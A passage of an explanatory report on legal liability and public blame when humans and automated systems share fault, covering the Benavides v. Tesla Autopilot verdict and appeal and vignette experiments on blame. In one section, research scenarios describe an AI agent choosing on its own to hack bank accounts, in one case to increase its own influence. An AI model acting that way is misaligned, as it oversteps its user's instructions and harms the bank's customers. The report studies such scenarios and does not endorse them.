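| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Joint only above 50% of fault | $330,000 | $670,000 |
| Joint for economic losses only | $598,000 | $402,000 |

The case against joint and several liability is that a defendant with a small share of the fault can owe a large share of the damages. In Walt Disney World v. Wood (1987), a woman was hurt on a miniature racing track when her fiancé drove his car into hers. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney. Florida's Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of the damages. The state largely abolished joint and several liability in 2006.

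The argument in favour is that the whole injury, not just a third of it, would usually not have happened without the developer's error. Someone has to bear the share the overseer doesn't pay, and on this view it should be a party that did something wrong.

The problem is smaller when the overseer is an employee, because the deployer is vicariously liable and normally has to cover the overseer's share. Deployers and developers can also agree by contract which of them will ultimately bear the cost. Such an agreement does not bind the victim, who can still sue either.

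A settlement with one defendant can change what the other owes. Suppose the overseer settles with the bystander for $100,000 before trial in a state with joint and several liability. Some states subtract the settlement from the damages, which leaves the developer owing $900,000. Others subtract the overseer's percentage of fault, which leaves $330,000. The first method encourages victims to settle for a small sum with a poor defendant and pursue the rich one for the rest. Under several liability, the developer owes $330,000 regardless of the settlement.

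### How juries arrive at the percentages

Juries set the percentages without a formula from the judge or calculated shares of causation. The apportionment volume of the Restatement (Third) of Torts (2000) lists two groups of factors. The first is the nature of each party's risky conduct, including any awareness of the risk, indifference to it or intention to cause harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The Restatement doesn't assign weights to these factors, so two sensible juries could hear the same evidence and choose quite different percentages.

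The comparison is harder in defective product cases, because the jury has to weigh a person's carelessness against a flaw in a design. In Daly v. General Motors (1978), California's Supreme Court acknowledged the objection that these are different kinds of thing, but allowed the comparison because it expected juries to manage it in practice. The jury in Benavides had to make the same kind of comparison. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group that supports Tesla's appeal, points out that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability. The jury therefore gave Tesla a percentage without having to decide how careless it had been.

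Juries don't explain their percentages, and judges seldom change them. To challenge the jury's division in federal court in Miami, Tesla had to argue that it was against the "manifest weight" of the evidence. In a state with a 50% threshold, a difference of one or two points in this rough judgment can decide whether an injured overseer recovers half the loss or nothing.

### The crash in Key Largo

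On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, along Card Sound Road, which he used every week. The road ends at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside their Chevrolet Tahoe, parked off the road beyond the junction. McGee was reaching for his dropped phone when his car crossed the junction at about 62 mph and pushed the Tahoe into them. Benavides died and Angulo was badly hurt.

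The case only partly fits the pattern of a machine that drives while a human watches, because McGee and Autopilot were both controlling the car at the time. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, and McGee had gone faster by pressing the accelerator. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, this suspended Autopilot's speed limit, but the car continued to steer, as Tesla had designed it to. The parties disagreed about whether the automatic emergency brake was still available.

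McGee admitted fault from the beginning. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and later said nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about eleven seconds at his speed. He also knew the car would not stop for the sign by itself.

The car had given warnings, but not when they would have helped most. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) counted one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds. According to the court, the last of these came 66 seconds before the impact. The car gave no further warning until 1.65 seconds before it hit the Tahoe, when Autopilot switched itself off and a message appeared on the screen.

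### What each side told the jury

McGee settled with the victims and was not a defendant at the trial. His share still counted, because Florida juries can assign fault to people who are not in the case. Every percentage point the jury gave him would reduce what Tesla owed.

The plaintiffs accepted that McGee was at fault and argued that Tesla was too. They said Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on that road, monitored drivers with a camera, and made the car brake for the hazards it had detected. They also criticized Tesla's warnings. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for them, later said in a podcast that the car had detected the end of the road several seconds ahead and planned a path into the wilderness beyond it.

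Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had his hands on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator, so in Tesla's view he was driving the car and had overridden the features that might have helped. In response to evidence that the car had detected the Tahoe, Tesla said the detection came from software running in "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not brake or steer. Tesla also tested the best-rated cars of 2019 and found none that could have avoided the collision at that speed.

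Those tests are a good answer to the claim about braking but a weaker one to the claims about blocking and monitoring, which concern whether McGee would have been looking at the road. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom had held that, despite McGee's admissions, his careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (reported in Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

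On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla called the verdict "wrong" and said the plaintiffs had blamed the car even though the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day (Michigan Public, 2025).

### From $129 million to $243 million

The jury put the compensatory damages at $129 million: $70 million for Angulo, and $35 million and $24 million for Benavides's family. Florida has several liability, so Tesla owed 33% of each amount:

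| Award | Full amount | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Benavides family, first award | $35 million | $11.55 million |
| Benavides family, second award | $24 million | $7.92 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

The other $86.43 million was McGee's share. The plaintiffs could not collect it from Tesla, and they had already settled their claims against him. Under joint and several liability, Tesla might have had to pay most of it.

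The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million. Punitive damages are meant to punish a particular defendant, so courts do not divide them by percentages of fault. McGee was not a defendant, so the jury could not have awarded punitive damages against him.

Punitive damages raised the total award to $329 million, and Tesla owed 74% of it, although the jury had assigned the company only a third of the fault. The amount it owed was nearly twice the plaintiffs' full compensatory damages.

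WSHB, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, thinks Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was central to this outcome. Florida law allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Before the trial, Bloom ruled that a jury could find from the marketing, together with evidence about design and warnings, that Tesla had consciously disregarded a known danger.

### The appeal on defect and causation

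Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages, and she refused in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she concluded that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and found no new arguments in Tesla's request. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

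In its motion to Bloom, Tesla argued that the car met the industry standards of 2019 and that no car on sale then had all the features the plaintiffs wanted. On causation, it said the plaintiffs' experts were guessing when they testified that a camera or a block on that road would have changed McGee's behaviour. Tesla argued that even if it bore some fault, McGee's share should have been "much closer to 100% than 67%".

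Tesla's best argument on causation is that it requires guessing what McGee would have done in a different car. Nobody can know that, but a civil jury has to decide only what is more probable, and this one had evidence about his habits. Autopilot had already locked him out once on that trip for inattention, and one more warning would have locked him out again.

Tesla also has a procedural argument that may be more dangerous to the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs gave the jury several theories of what was wrong with the car, and Tesla says it should get a new trial if even one of them lacks support in the evidence. If the court agrees, the plaintiffs could lose the verdict over the braking claim even if their claims about blocking and monitoring were sound.

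All the outside briefs that news reports and interest groups have publicised support Tesla. Besides the US Chamber of Commerce and its partners, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial, or failing that, to remove or reduce the punitive damages.

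### The appeal on punitive damages

Tesla's position is stronger on punitive damages. Florida's Supreme Court has required a reckless disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter", and plaintiffs must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for ordinary damages. The Florida appeals court that rejected punitive damages in Tesla v. Banner also relied on Autopilot's compliance with industry standards and on Tesla's warnings against misuse. Federal courts must normally follow such decisions when they apply state law. Bloom treated Banner as different because it was at an earlier stage, with the plaintiff still asking to add a claim for punitive damages. Tesla and the Washington Legal Foundation reply that the plaintiff in Banner had already gathered the evidence by then.

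The Washington Legal Foundation also argues that a company should not face punitive damages when a third party was mainly at fault. According to the foundation, the plaintiffs respond that Autopilot induces drivers to be reckless. If the court adopted the foundation's rule, punitive damages would be almost impossible to win when a driver fails to correct a machine, because the driver will often bear more than half the fault. But a driver's large share of the fault in one crash is weak evidence of whether the company knowingly sold a dangerous system to thousands of other people.

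What the jury was punishing is also disputed. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent expert recovered it. Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, because it happened after the crash and did not injure anyone. Yet Cummings said in the podcast that the jury had understood the punitive damages to be for a cover-up, and Tesla attached the transcript to its motion. Her remark is only an outsider's guess about the jury. Bloom did sanction Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations over the data, Electrek reports.

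If some punitive damages survive, the percentages of fault matter again. Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages in most cases, and the parties disagree about which compensatory figure to use. The plaintiffs, like Bloom, use the full $129 million, which sets the cap at $387 million, well above the punitive award. Tesla uses only its $42.57 million share, which sets the cap at $127.71 million.

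Tesla's supporters give the example of a defendant that is 1% at fault for a $1 million loss. It would owe $10,000 in compensation, but up to $3 million in punitive damages if the cap depended on the full loss. They also rely on Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco (2023), in which Florida's Supreme Court compared punitive damages with the compensation left after a reduction for fault. Tesla concedes that Coates did not expressly decide how to calculate the cap. One argument for the plaintiffs' figure is that a company whose misconduct helped kill someone helped cause the whole death, whatever its percentage of fault.

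The US Constitution separately limits punitive damages. Courts consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. The US Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages may have to be no higher than compensatory damages when those are already substantial. Tesla says the $200 million award is more than 9,500 times the maximum federal penalty of $21,000 per vehicle. According to the Chamber's brief, the maximum for a related series of violations is $105 million. The award is less than twice that amount, but Tesla replies that the jury could punish it only for McGee's car.

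If the appeals court upholds the finding of liability and the compensatory damages, these are the main possibilities:

| Punitive damages | Tesla pays in total | Tesla's share of all damages |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million, as the jury decided | $242.57 million | 74% |
| $127.71 million, three times Tesla's compensatory share | $170.28 million | 66% |
| $42.57 million, equal to Tesla's compensatory share | $85.14 million | 50% |
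| None | $42.57 million | 33% |

Even under the cap Tesla proposes, it would owe about two-thirds of the damages, though the jury assigned it a third of the fault. The payments would match the jury's percentages only if there were no punitive damages.

The compensatory damages could fall too. The jury awarded $20 million more than the plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for. Tesla wants the total cut to $69 million, which would reduce its share to about $23 million.

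Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' earlier offer to settle for $60 million. If Tesla had owed only the compensatory damages, refusing would have saved it about $17 million, before interest and legal costs. With any of the punitive awards in the table added, settling would have been cheaper.

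## Whom do people blame when a driver and an automated car both fail?

When a driver and an automated car both fail, people who read about the crash tend to blame the driver more, but in the most representative American sample the difference was small. By contrast, when only one party fails, several experiments have found that people judge a machine more harshly than a human for the same mistake. Nearly all the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short invented story about a crash and rate how much each party is to blame, usually from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign participants to different versions of the story, so they can attribute differences in average ratings to what they changed.

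### Five studies of shared control

Awad and Levine ran five such studies in the United States between November 2016 and March 2019. In Study 1, 786 people each read about a car with a primary and a secondary driver. Each driver could be a human or a machine, which made four kinds of car. Every participant read two stories in which a pedestrian was killed, one involving a bad intervention and the other a missed intervention. They then rated how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. Awad and Levine combined the two ratings into one measure called "blame", so the study's results mix moral blame with causal responsibility.

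When one driver overrode the other's safe course and hit a pedestrian, participants mostly blamed the driver that had made the mistake. That driver received an average blame rating of about 83 points, compared with about 19 for the driver that had stayed on the safe course. The ratings did not differ reliably between human and machine drivers. People therefore put most of the blame on a Guardian-type car when its software overrides a safe driver, and Awad and Levine advise manufacturers of such cars to prepare for this blame.

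After a missed intervention, participants in all five studies blamed the human more:

| Study | Participants | Story | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 paid online workers | Swerving would have saved the pedestrian | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 paid online workers | Same as Study 1 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 paid online workers | The car must hit either one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
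| 4 | 375 paid online workers | Mock news article about a death that swerving would have prevented | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 people representative of the US population | Same as Study 4 | 2.6 |

The gap in Study 3 is probably small because someone dies in the story whatever the drivers do, and participants drew only modest distinctions between right and wrong choices. Even after a bad intervention, a driver that steered into five people received only 12 points more blame than one that had chosen to hit one person.

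The fall from 10.7 points in Study 4 to 2.6 in Study 5 matters more, because both studies used the same article and only the participants differed. Studies 1 to 4 recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For Study 5, the polling company YouGov supplied a sample that matched the US population in age, gender, race and education. Its median age was 49, compared with 32 or 33 in Studies 1 and 2. Awad and Levine did not establish whether age or something else caused the fall. The Study 5 sample was large enough to show that the 2.6-point gap is probably real and that the gap among Americans in general is unlikely to be much more than 4 points.

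In Study 5, blame ratings averaged about 69 points for the human and 66 for the machine. Converted to shares of fault, that is 51% and 49%. The same conversion gives 56% and 44% for Study 1. This is only a rough illustration, because participants did not have to divide the blame, but it shows that people who blame the driver more do not necessarily excuse the machine.

People also blame the machine less when it shares control with a human. In Study 1, a machine that drove averaged 68 points when another machine monitored it and 57 when a human did, even though the driving was identical. A machine that monitored another driver averaged 68 points if that driver was a machine and 53 if it was a human. In Study 2, the machine averaged 76 points in a fully automated car, 60 in an Autopilot-type car and 49 in a Guardian-type car.

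These results support Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, because putting a human in the car reduced the blame on the machine for the same behaviour. They also suggest that a developer could benefit from keeping a human in the car even if that human prevented few accidents. Study 5 did not include a car without a human, so it does not show whether this effect also shrinks in a representative sample.

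Participants did not follow the doctrine of last clear chance, which puts responsibility on the party who had the last opportunity to avoid the harm. Being the secondary driver, who acts last, changed a party's blame by less than 2 points in four of the studies. In Study 2, participants blamed the secondary driver about 7 points less than the primary driver.

Awad and Levine think their results hold outside the laboratory because the public also focused on the driver after two early fatal crashes, one involving a Tesla in 2016 and one involving an Uber in Tempe. This is weak confirmation, since they got the hypothesis from those same crashes.

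### Drivers who had little chance to react

In Awad and Levine's stories, the human could have swerved in time. Beckers and colleagues asked people about a driver who might not have been able to react in time. They recruited 250 people with driving licences, most of whom had rarely or never driven a partially automated car, and analysed the answers of 238. In their story, a car drives itself well for a long time, meets a situation it cannot handle and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver does not, and the car crashes. Depending on the version, the driver had been watching the road, looking for a podcast for a few seconds, reading the news on the car's screen for a few minutes, or letting their mind wander.

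Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the situation and less able to take control, but they still held the distracted driver more responsible than the attentive one. It made no significant difference whether the driver had chosen to use the screen or had drifted into a daydream. Participants did not shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer. In the statistical model, the car's responsibility score was about 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points lower.

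Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because they think responsibility should match a driver's ability to control the car. The participants have a good answer in the case of the driver who was reading the news, because that driver caused their own inability to react. The daydreaming driver has more reason to complain, since people's minds tend to wander when they supervise a machine for a long time. Participants offered similar reasons for blaming both kinds of driver, so they may not have thought much about this difference.

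Most of those reasons concerned what the driver had agreed to. Participants wrote that the driver was supposed to supervise, had chosen to use such a car, or should have known from the manual what the car required. The few who mentioned the limits of human attention or reaction speed held the driver less responsible. The researchers had not told participants about the evidence on takeovers, so people who know that evidence might judge differently.

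The gap between driver and car was several times larger than in any of Awad and Levine's studies. The request to take over may explain this. In Awad and Levine's stories, the machine keeps heading for the pedestrian, which is plainly an error. In the story by Beckers and colleagues, the car detects a problem and signals the driver to take over, so participants may have seen only the driver's failure. The San Antonio crash was closer to Awad and Levine's stories, because Ford's software never reacted to the stopped Honda.

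### When only one party fails

Liu and Du (2021) found a bias against the machine in experiments using stories about a car that drives itself under human supervision. Either the automation or the human caused the crash. According to the Society for Risk Analysis's summary, *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants assigned more blame to the automation and its manufacturer than to a human who caused such a crash. When the automation had caused the crash, they also thought the victim should receive more compensation and considered the crash more severe and less acceptable, whether the victim was injured or died.

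Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, studied crashes in which a human or a machine drove alone. The 198 people in their first study and 317 in their second read several stories about a driver that made a mistake and crashed. Some read only about human drivers and others only about machines. The situations were either simple or complex, and the second study added novel ones, such as a stationary vehicle that a driver can pass only by illegally crossing the central line.

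The machines received more blame overall, although the result for simple situations in the second study was inconclusive. All drivers received less blame in harder situations. In the second study, blame averaged about 73 points in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants blamed machines more than humans in both novel and complex situations. Franklin and colleagues had thought people might make allowances for each kind of driver's weaknesses, because software struggles with novelty and humans with split-second decisions.

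This bias may be strongest when people know little about the crash. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people from several countries to act as investigators after a taxi hit another car. Given a deliberately vague account, participants assigned 64 points of blame to a self-driving taxi and 60 to a human taxi driver. Once they learned more, such as whether the driver could have foreseen the crash and had tried to prevent it, they blamed the two about equally. But they still gave the company behind the self-driving taxi 68 points and the human driver's company only 35.

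From Study 2 onwards, each participant in Awad and Levine's studies rated the human and either the car or the company, but never both the car and the company. The studies may therefore have missed some of the blame people would put on the machine's side. If people blame a company in addition to its car, they could hold the two together more responsible than the driver, despite the 2.6-point gap in ratings.

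### Why the results differ

The experiments asked about different situations:

| Experiment | Who failed | Was a human supervising or driving alongside the machine? | Who received more blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and Levine, missed intervention | Both | Yes | The human |
| Awad and Levine, bad intervention | One | Yes | Whoever failed |
| Beckers and colleagues | The driver, after the car asked for help | Yes | The human |
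| Liu and Du | One | Yes | The machine |
| Franklin and colleagues | One | No | The machine |
| Stojilović and colleagues | Unclear at first | No | The machine at first, then neither |

The number of failures explains only part of the disagreement. When the machine alone fails, people can compare it only with how they think a driver should behave, but when a human fails too, they can compare the two, and the human may look like the one who should have known better. However, Awad and Levine's bad interventions and Liu and Du's cases both involved a single failure under shared control, and only Liu and Du found a reliable bias against the machine. The two teams used different stories and participants, and their results do not show which difference mattered.

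The way researchers ask for judgments matters too. In the experiments by Franklin and colleagues, each participant read about only one kind of driver, so none compared a human with a machine. Awad and Levine's participants rated both parties to the same crash, so blaming one party more could lead them to blame the other less. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found this trade-off in one of their three studies, which together had 628 participants.

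Outside driving, Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* compared two ways of asking people whom they blame for misconduct by AI systems. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, people who saw an AI as human-like blamed the company behind it less when they had to divide the blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party independently. Since juries divide fault by percentages, experiments that make people do the same may be more relevant to court cases than those that use separate ratings.

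The third difference is whether the human could override the machine. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues) found that people blame a human more for an AI system's mistake if they know the human could have taken control. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick) found that people shifted blame to others as the human driver became less involved in the harm.

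Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, tested how control affects judgments of responsibility among 1,657 people in China and South Korea. Their stories were modelled on the Tempe crash, and the human was a supervisor, a backup driver or a passenger. Participants held the human less responsible the more the car did by itself, partly because they thought the human had less control. This was true whether participants rated responsibility or divided it among the parties, so the way of asking does not explain the pattern. The result was also the same in both countries and for both injuries and deaths.

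These findings seem to conflict with those of Beckers and colleagues, whose participants did not blame drivers less when the drivers were less able to react. The findings could both be true if people care whether a driver had the formal power to take control, but pay little attention to how well a real person could have used it. If so, people could blame a driver who had a steering wheel even for a crash that almost nobody could have prevented.

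Taking away all control does not remove all responsibility, however, as Zhai and colleagues found for the occupants of driverless cars in *Not in Control, but Liable?*

### Replications in Britain and East Asia

Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, compared three arrangements in one experiment. They ran it first with 301 people in the United Kingdom and then with a representative British sample of 988. Each participant read about one arrangement, applied both to driving and to air traffic control:

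- The AI was a tool. It made a miscalculation, and the human in charge misjudged the situation as a result.
- The AI was a trainee. It made a misjudgement, and its human supervisor failed to intervene.
- The AI was the manager. It had sole control and made a misjudgement.

In Mei and colleagues' study, participants blamed the human more than the AI only when the AI was a trainee and the human supervising it failed to intervene. This held in both driving and air traffic control. They call the trainee arrangement "Level 3", but it is closer to SAE's level 2 because the human supervises the machine's actions. Awad co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent replication of his earlier work, though the sample was new and from another country.

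The AI tool result complicates Awad and Levine's finding. Both parties made mistakes in that story too, and the human made the final decision, but participants blamed the AI more. People may expect a supervisor to catch a trainee's errors but think it reasonable to trust a calculation. Mei and colleagues paired each arrangement with only one kind of failure, so they could not separate the effect of the human's role from that of the mistake.

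Meier and colleagues also used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine acted independently and neither supervised the other. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine, so a second failure alone did not lead them to blame the human more. Along with the results from Britain, this suggests that people blame the human more because the human failed as a supervisor, not simply for being human.

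Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2023), a team in China, found a more even division of responsibility. In *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes*, they analysed public comments on the Tempe case and then ran an experiment based on it. The commenters held Uber's test driver more responsible than the car's manufacturer, but still held the manufacturer partly responsible. In the experiment, participants divided responsibility equally between the manufacturer and an ordinary driver. People may expect more of a test driver because watching the road is the driver's job.

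Some commenters argued that boredom inevitably dulls a supervising driver's attention, while others thought the test driver could have stayed alert. The researchers varied whether staying alert was possible, but this had no significant effect on judgments of responsibility, consistent with Beckers and colleagues' finding on daydreaming. Zhai, Wang and Liu found that participants in China and South Korea wanted the driver and the manufacturer to share responsibility when both had contributed to a crash.

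The equal division in the Chinese team's experiment is close to the nearly even ratings in Awad and Levine's representative sample, but far from the division that Beckers and colleagues found. This suggests that a request to take over, or some other detail of the story, can matter more than the participants' nationality. Researchers have tested too few countries to say much about the effect of culture.

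People may also blame something that an experiment leaves out. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service personnel, cites an analysis of social media comments on automated vehicle crashes. The commenters blamed publicity about the vehicles as well as the software and the drivers. Awad and Levine's participants could not have blamed publicity, except perhaps by giving the company a higher rating.

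### Other explanations

Perceived control is the best-supported explanation, but it does not explain why people blame a machine more than a human when each drives alone. Franklin and colleagues' participants thought a mistake slightly more likely from a machine than from a human, with average ratings of 5.35 and 5.02. This is evidence against a possibility the researchers considered, that people expect machines to drive better and are therefore more disappointed when they crash. But the researchers asked about mistakes only after participants had read several crash stories, so the answers may not show what people expected beforehand.

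Franklin and colleagues also suggest that people hold machines to a higher standard regardless of what they expect of them, but the study did not test this directly. Participants who trusted automated vehicles more also blamed them more, which fits the idea, but trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

Emotion might also explain the bias that Liu and Du found. According to the Society for Risk Analysis, crashes caused by automation may evoke stronger negative feelings, and anger can make people assign more blame. But emotion alone does not explain why the bias reverses when a supervising human also fails, unless the human's failure makes people even angrier.

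There is better evidence that people consider what a driver could have foreseen. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues compared human and automated drivers in six identical crashes, and participants blamed the automated car more in five. In the sixth, a car passing a stopped bus hit pedestrians crossing in front of the bus, and participants blamed a human driver more. People would expect a human driver to know that pedestrians often cross near a stopped bus, and a follow-up study linked the reversal to this expectation. Beckers and colleagues think foreseeability may also explain why people blame supervising drivers, who should anticipate that the automation could fail. Their participants' comments are consistent with that, but the experiment did not vary what the driver could foresee.

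Awad and Levine offer only conjectures to explain their main result. Psychologists have found that people prefer to explain an event by a voluntary act rather than a physical cause, and people may be unsure which one a machine's decision is. But if they saw the machine as a mere object, they would presumably give it no credit either. *Intelligence brings responsibility* describes an experiment in which an AI assistant helped a human driver. Participants held the assistant less responsible than the driver when the car crashed, but about equally responsible when the car avoided a crash.

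Awad and Levine also wonder whether their effect will fade as people get used to dealing with machines as moral actors. The British results show that it still existed in the mid-2020s. But most participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues had little or no experience of partial automation, and people who supervise a partially automated car every day may judge another driver's lapse differently.

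## Whom do people blame when the machine is an adviser or an autonomous agent?

When an AI agent causes harm, people mostly blame whichever party chose the harmful act. They blame the user more if the user ordered the act, and the agent more if the user only set a goal. Most experiments have found that people blame an AI system for bad advice about as much as they would blame a human adviser. But few of those experiments asked about the person who followed the advice.

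### An agent that hacks a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five vignette studies based on one story. In it, a man uses a popular AI system, and hundreds of accounts at a bank are hacked, with losses of millions of dollars. Participants in Britain and the United States rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how far it could have foreseen them. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution.

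In the Study 1 scenario, Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and it chose by itself to hack the accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI 80 points for causing the losses and Brown 42. For blame, they gave the AI 78 points and Brown 45.

Study 2, with about 160 participants, varied how much Brown specified in his instructions to the AI. When he told it to get the money by breaking into the bank's accounts, participants rated him as more of a cause than the AI, by 82 points to 62. Yet they thought the losses about equally unlikely without Brown (24) and without the AI (22), so in effect they saw both as but-for causes, as a court would. The wording may have contributed to Brown's higher rating, because the story called him "malicious" only when he had ordered the hacking.

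In another version, Brown asked for nothing and only told the AI about his political plans. The AI decided that money would increase its own influence. Participants judged both parties almost exactly as they did when Brown had asked for money. He still received 49 points of blame, so a rating near 50 doesn't mean that people would make someone pay half the damages.

Study 3 swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The average ratings from Studies 2 and 3 were:

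| Instruction | Who chose to hack | Cause: Brown | Cause: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack | Brown | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Brown tells the AI to get money | AI | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI tells Brown to hack | AI, and Brown complied | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells Brown to get money | Brown | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

Participants blamed Brown more in both of the swapped stories. He received between 20 and 40 points more blame than the AI did in the same role. For hacking on the other's orders, for example, he got 87 points and the AI got 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human can refuse an order but see an AI as more or less compelled to carry it out. However, the comparison between the two studies is not randomised, because the researchers recruited the groups separately. Participants in Study 3 were also about seven years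 older on average.

### A careless developer and an absent user

Study 4 added the AI's developer to the stories in which Brown gives the instruction. When he ordered the hacking, the developer had already learned from tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. When he asked only for money, the developer had not tested the system properly. In that version Brown also went grocery shopping while the AI worked, although the developer said that users were expected to supervise it continuously. The blame ratings were:

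| Story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking, and the developer had ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Brown asks for money and leaves, and the developer had tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

The second story resembles a missed intervention, because the agent does wrong while the person who should be watching is absent. In most driving experiments, people blame the human supervisor more than the machine, but here Brown received about half as much blame as the AI. People may not think of an agent's user as on duty the way a driver is. The AI had also committed a serious crime rather than a driving error. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered, but it suggests that findings about inattentive drivers may not apply to people who leave an agent to work alone.

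Carro and Lagnado conclude that a developer's presence lowers ratings of the user but hardly affects those of the AI. In the story where Brown, the user, asks for money, his blame rating fell from 50 points in Study 2 to 36 when a developer was present, and his causal rating fell from 51 to 38. Ratings of the AI did not change significantly. When Brown ordered the hacking, his ratings for cause and blame did not fall at all.

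The effect on the user may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Study 2 included a paragraph about Brown's political ambitions that Study 4 left out. Study 1 also omitted it, and Brown's ratings there were lower than in Study 2, at 45 for blame and 42 for cause. The developer in Study 4 was careless in both versions, so the results don't show how people would judge a developer that had tested its product well.

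Even describing the AI in more detail seems to reduce how much people blame the user. In Study 5, the story explained that the agent consisted of a language model, which planned the steps, and a tool that carried them out. When Brown had asked only for money, his blame rating was 28 points, compared with 50 in Study 2. The missing paragraph may again explain some of the difference, but probably not all. If the effect is real, a user's lawyer would have a reason to describe the agent's components in detail, although the jury would learn nothing new about what the user did.

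All five studies used a story about the same bank and the same crime, and most versions had only 50 to 80 readers. People may judge a user differently when an agent makes a mistake that isn't a crime, such as deleting the wrong files.

### When neither party instructs the other

Experiments by Meier and colleagues showed that when a human and a machine act independently, people blame whichever broke a norm. The researchers infer that once people see a machine as autonomous, they hold it to the same moral standards as a human.

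The hacking studies support part of this conclusion. When only one party had chosen a crime, participants blamed that party more, whether it was Brown or the AI. But they gave Brown 94 points for that choice and the AI only 74, so they didn't judge the two by quite the same standard. People may find it easier to attribute a criminal purpose to a human than to software, which would matter more for bank hacking than for a careless error.

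*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examined how people assign responsibility when they don't know who made the mistake. It used stories about a bank's lending team, made up of a human employee and either an AI system or a colleague. An audit found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault. In four studies with about 1,800 participants, people divided responsibility between the two members on a 100-point scale.

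Participants gave the employee 7 to 14 more points when the partner was an AI. In one study, they gave the employee about 65 points for a filing error made with an AI and 54 for the same error made with a colleague. The effect also appeared when participants imagined being the employee, though people usually prefer to blame someone else.

People blame an AI heavily when a story makes clear that it chose the harmful act, but they suspect the human when this is unclear. A user who can produce a log of the agent's decisions may therefore face much less blame than one who cannot.

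### Bad advice from a machine

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) describes two experiments based on 100 real cases from the records of COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, have used in bail decisions. In the first, 200 participants each read about eight defendants. An AI program had advised a judge on whether to release four of them, and a human adviser had done so for the other four. Participants also learned whether each defendant had committed another crime within two years. In the second experiment, with 194 participants, the AI program or a human judge decided whether to release the defendant.

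In both experiments, participants rated AI and humans similarly for blame, for causing the outcome and for having to compensate anyone harmed. They did not blame either very much. Blame and compensation received the lowest ratings of the eight kinds of responsibility in the survey. But participants were more willing to say that a human had the authority, the skills and the duty to do the job than to say that an AI did.

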